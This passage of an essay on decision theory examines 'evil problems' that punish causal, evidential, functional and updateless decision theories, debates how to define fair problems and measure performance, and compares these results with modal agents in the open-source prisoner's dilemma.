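Evil problems can still trouble CDT by making its advice change whenever the agent expects to follow it, which is a worry even for someone who doesn't care about earnings. Suppose Omega has put $100 in whichever of two boxes a simulated CDT agent didn't take. A real CDT agent that expects to take box 1 concludes that the money is in box 2, and so prefers box 2. But as soon as it expects to take box 2, it prefers box 1. Gibbard and Harper discussed the same instability in the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was always going to look for him.

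The argument from riches counts against evidential decision theory (EDT) as well as causal decision theory. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in box B if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Under EDT, you should take both boxes, because once you can see the million, taking the extra $1,000 is better news. Followers of EDT therefore nearly always find box B empty.

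David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor rewards irrationality by EDT's standard instead of CDT's. The predictor leaves a million only for people he predicts will choose irrationally by that standard, and he convinces them of this. Lewis argued that the case is contradictory. Once people believe that the predictor has rewarded a certain choice in advance, making that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT recommends it and it is no longer irrational by EDT's standard.

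This argument doesn't rule out an evil problem for EDT. Suppose Omega simulates an EDT agent choosing between two boxes and puts $100 in the box the simulated agent didn't take. A real EDT agent that is sure it will match the simulation expects nothing from either box, so neither choice is better news than the other, and neither is irrational by EDT's standard. The agent picks one and gets nothing. A follower of another theory who can work out which box the simulated agent took will take the other and get $100. Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise because Omega rewards choosing differently from an EDT agent, which need not be irrational.

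The dispute is still open. *Richness and rationality*, an article in *Synthese*, argues that the "why ain'cha rich?" objection doesn't settle whether causal decision theory (CDT) is adequate. According to Schwarz's textbook, Newcomb's problem has been debated for more than 50 years, with "no consensus in sight".

### What the defenders of functional decision theory claim

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) are the firmest supporters of the premise that earnings decide which theory is right. Their *Functional Decision Theory* proposes a successor to TDT, functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. A good predictor's prediction depends on the same function, so an FDT agent takes only box B, even when it can see that the box is full. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020)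 presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. William MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationalist community take FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists do not.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor can reward a bad theory. Their example is a predictor that pays exactly the people who follow the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. We know from other cases that this rule is bad, so it is reasonable to explain its success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Explaining the success of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem the same way begs the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

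They also deny that one-boxing is the same kind of mistake as managing the news. In their test case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent would gladly sign a contract to take one box if the contract took effect before the prediction, because signing would make a full box more likely. The same agent would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing would do nothing to prevent cancer. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, so it does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in the smoking case.

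Their claim about optimality is more guarded than this record might suggest. They write that "no one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings". They set aside problems that punish an agent for its decision procedure or for what it would do in a different problem. An example of the second kind is a mind reader who gives a million to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On the remaining problems, which they call fair, they say that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT, and that some theory may match or outperform all rivals if someone can formalise fairness satisfactorily. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

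A footnote, however, describes a game that comes close. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result, which makes the game an evil problem for FDT, but they reply that it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think her score in "act differently from Fiona" should be compared with a CDT agent's score in "act differently from the CDT agent", though they say it's unclear how to find such counterparts in a principled, general way.

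They admit the counterexample but deny that it counts. That is hard to reconcile with their claim, at the end of the same discussion, that FDT gives an agent the "optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters". They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say they don't know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories or how to define optimality formally.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) don't limit themselves to fair problems. They want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They argue that an agent should choose a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, instead of waiting for an observation before choosing an action. An agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that waits, but the reverse isn't always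 true.

Soares and Fallenstein don't claim that updateless decision theory (UDT), which works this way, is optimal. In an example they take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. UDT predicts this and writes 1. That is the best reply to 9, but the human might have written a lower number if he had been facing an agent known for never backing down. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a case where UDT misidentifies the best policy.

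*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* says that UDT gets "the best provably attainable outcome" when it evaluates its own actions. This is a weaker standard than getting the best outcome, as Fallenstein's problem with the safe and the risky action shows.

### The choice of yardstick

Even if the correct theory is the one that does best, we still have to choose a measure of performance, and different measures favour different theories. Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee report on an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

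The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is the clearest example. The table shows how much an FDT agent and a CDT agent each earn when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If box B is empty, both agents take both boxes.

| | Finds box B full | Finds box B empty | Average over many plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| **CDT agent** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

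In the same situation, the CDT agent never does worse than the FDT agent and sometimes does better. On average, though, the FDT agent earns 90 times as much. Both comparisons are correct. They differ because the FDT agent finds a full box 99 times in 100, and the CDT agent only once.

Blackmail is a similar case. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. According to FDT, you shouldn't pay, because agents who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since once you are being blackmailed, not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He doesn't think this refutes FDT, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

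In a January 2019 comment, he says he prefers to judge decision theories by which gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He adds that he can't prove his measure is the better one.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a one-boxer and a two-boxer debate the question. The two-boxer comes to measure success by how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not by how much it ends up with. Two-boxers always add $1,000 to whatever the predictor left, so they can create more wealth than one-boxers while ending up poorer.

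Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument against judging theories by dominance. Causalists often defend two-boxing by saying that it dominates one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B. Their reply is that this comparison holds the prediction fixed while the action changes, which is CDT's method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Every theory has its own such method, and so its own notion of dominance, and none is neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to judge theories by utility achieved. Schwarz objects that utility achieved isn't neutral either until someone specifies which situations to compare and how to weight them.

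The impossibility results also rely on a particular measure. Modal UDT fails its evil problem only by comparison with another agent, such as the rule "always take action 2". We could instead ask what modal UDT would have got by acting differently, supposing that the problem would still have copied its choice. It would have got the second-best outcome whatever it did, so by this measure it made no mistake.

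### Can "fair" keep Newcomb's problem and exclude the evil ones?

Someone who wants FDT or something like it to be optimal needs a definition of fairness that includes Newcomb's problem but excludes evil problems. The definition from Fallenstein's proof includes both. Yudkowsky and Soares's own wording, which calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand, doesn't help either. It counts the game with Fiona's copy as fair, because the copy's choice is as settled as the contents of box B and everyone who makes the same choice gets the same treatment.

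The meaning of "depends" also matters. Schwarz points out that a causalist will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. If "depends" is meant in the evidential sense, EDT will often outperform FDT. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

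A more promising idea is to exclude problems that single out a theory. Newcomb's predictor examines whoever is choosing, whereas an evil problem is about one particular theory. Several commenters on drnickbone's post found his problems suspicious for this reason. But whether a problem mentions a theory can depend on its wording.

Modal UDT's own evil problem is a good illustration. With two actions, it gives the best outcome to action 2 at every height except 1, where it gives the best outcome to action 1. The formula □□⊥ → □⊥ is also true at every height except 1. PA therefore proves that the evil problem is equivalent to this one:

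Action 2 gets the best outcome if □□⊥ → □⊥, and action 1 gets it otherwise.

Someone who had never heard of modal UDT could have written this version of the problem, since it concerns only a fact about arithmetic. The fact is true, so action 2 is better, but modal UDT takes action 1 because PA can't prove the fact, although PA+2 can. A rule against mentioning theories would forbid one wording of the problem and allow the other. A rule that excluded both would also have to exclude what looks like an ordinary question about whether an agent knows enough arithmetic.

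Yudkowsky and Soares suggest instead keeping the problem but changing it to match the player. We can try this on drnickbone's Problem 1, in which Omega fills box B if a simulated TDT agent took only that box.

| | Omega simulated a TDT agent | Omega simulated a CDT agent | Omega simulated an agent with the player's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **CDT agent** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

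When Omega simulates an agent that uses the player's theory, the problem becomes Newcomb's problem, and TDT goes from losing by $1,000 to winning by $999,000, as the suggestion's proposers want.

Schwarz has an example that depends on the same choice. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives happily, and Schwarz concludes that FDT does worse. But if each agent's father followed the same theory as the agent, the CDT agent probably wouldn't exist, and a defender of FDT can conclude that FDT does better.

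It is hard to say in general when to make such a change. We have to decide what counts as following the same theory, which was already difficult with Alice and Bob, the two TDT programs that differ only in a comment. We also have to decide which agents in a problem to replace. If we replaced the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma too, every program would play only against its own copy. CooperateBot would then get 2, the most any program can get against its own copy, and would tie with FairBot. Under this version of fairness, programs would have no reason to read an opponent's code.

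A satisfactory definition of a fair problem may still exist, but each of these attempts either admits evil problems, excludes Newcomb's problem, or changes what the contest is about. Until someone finds a better one, we can only hope that some decision theory is optimal on fair problems, without being able to say exactly which problems those are.

### Which problems will agents meet?

Some people think the search for a definition is the wrong project. One commenter on drnickbone's post argued that whether a problem is fair matters less than whether we or our machines will ever face it. We know little about that now and may know more later, so the commenter saw a reason not to commit to a formal theory yet and to stay able to keep thinking about the question. In a later discussion, someone similarly asked for the theory with the best trade-offs over the problems we actually expect. If one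 theory does well on some problems and a second does well on the rest, a third could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply whichever theory suits it. The reply was that studying idealised classes of problems and building practical algorithms are separate jobs, and that both are useful.

This approach makes evil problems less worrying, but not harmless. Nobody has much reason to build a machine that pays everyone except the followers of one theory, but some ordinary situations resemble it. A burglar who tries the most popular safe combinations first is a danger to people who choose as most people do, while people with odd habits are safer only because they differ. As a way of choosing becomes more common, others have more reason to prepare for it.

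Yudkowsky and Soares argue that problems like Newcomb's are common. In one example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. If everyone knows that they all follow CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. In a group of FDT agents, each expects the others to reason the same way, so they all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to become more frequent as AI systems spread, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

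Schwarz agrees that situations like the twin prisoner's dilemma are common, but he would deal with them by changing what agents want instead of how they decide. In his version, two prisoners get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose a prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, so she wants to minimise the total.

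| Total years for both | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays silent** | 2 | 10 |
| **She confesses** | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. Likewise, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer is a poor target for blackmail, even if it follows CDT. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises.

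An engineer who knew what an agent would face could therefore choose the decision theory and desires that would do best there. The best choice may differ from one engineer to another. Schwarz notes that it would be wise not to build an FDT agent if someone were going to offer such agents only bad options. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he doesn't accept that FDT's advice is correct, because he thinks which agent is best to build and what it is rational to do are separate questions. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, since they find it strange to want a beloved daughter to follow a theory other than the correct one.

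### How far the comparison with modal agents goes

The results about modal agents have much in common with the results about decision theories. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle, because each prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. The opponent's cooperation corresponds to the million, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra thousand, so the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. FairBot corresponds to an Omega that fills box B exactly when PA proves that you will take only that box.

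The method of constructing a counterexample also carries over. To build either a punisher or an evil problem, someone starts with the agent and designs the environment around it, so greater intelligence does not protect the agent.

But the result for modal combat is stronger than the one for fair decision problems. Two fixed opponents, DefectBot and TrollBot, are enough to defeat every program, whereas no finite list of provably extensional problems defeats every version of modal UDT.

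No modal agent is best against every opponent because an opponent can respond to how you act against other opponents, as TrollBot does, or to what PA can prove about you, as Opponent 2 does. A fair problem can't depend on either. TrollBot closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's mind reader, who pays people for what they would do in a different problem, and they would call both TrollBot and the mind reader unfair. An opponent also gets a payoff of its own, so we can ask why anyone would submit it, whereas Omega gets no payoff and we can only ask how likely its problem is.

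Applying the strict standard of fairness to modal combat shows how different it is from decision theory. A modal opponent can respond only to what you did at lower heights, which an extensional problem has to ignore. So the only modal opponents that meet the standard are those whose moves don't depend on yours at all, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot. Against them, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so DefectBot is the best modal agent against all fair opponents.

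That theorem is true, but it leaves out FairBot, PrudentBot and everything else that made the open-source game worth studying. The same standard doesn't exclude the interesting problems in decision theory, because Omega can respond to the agent's actual action, which a modal opponent can't do.
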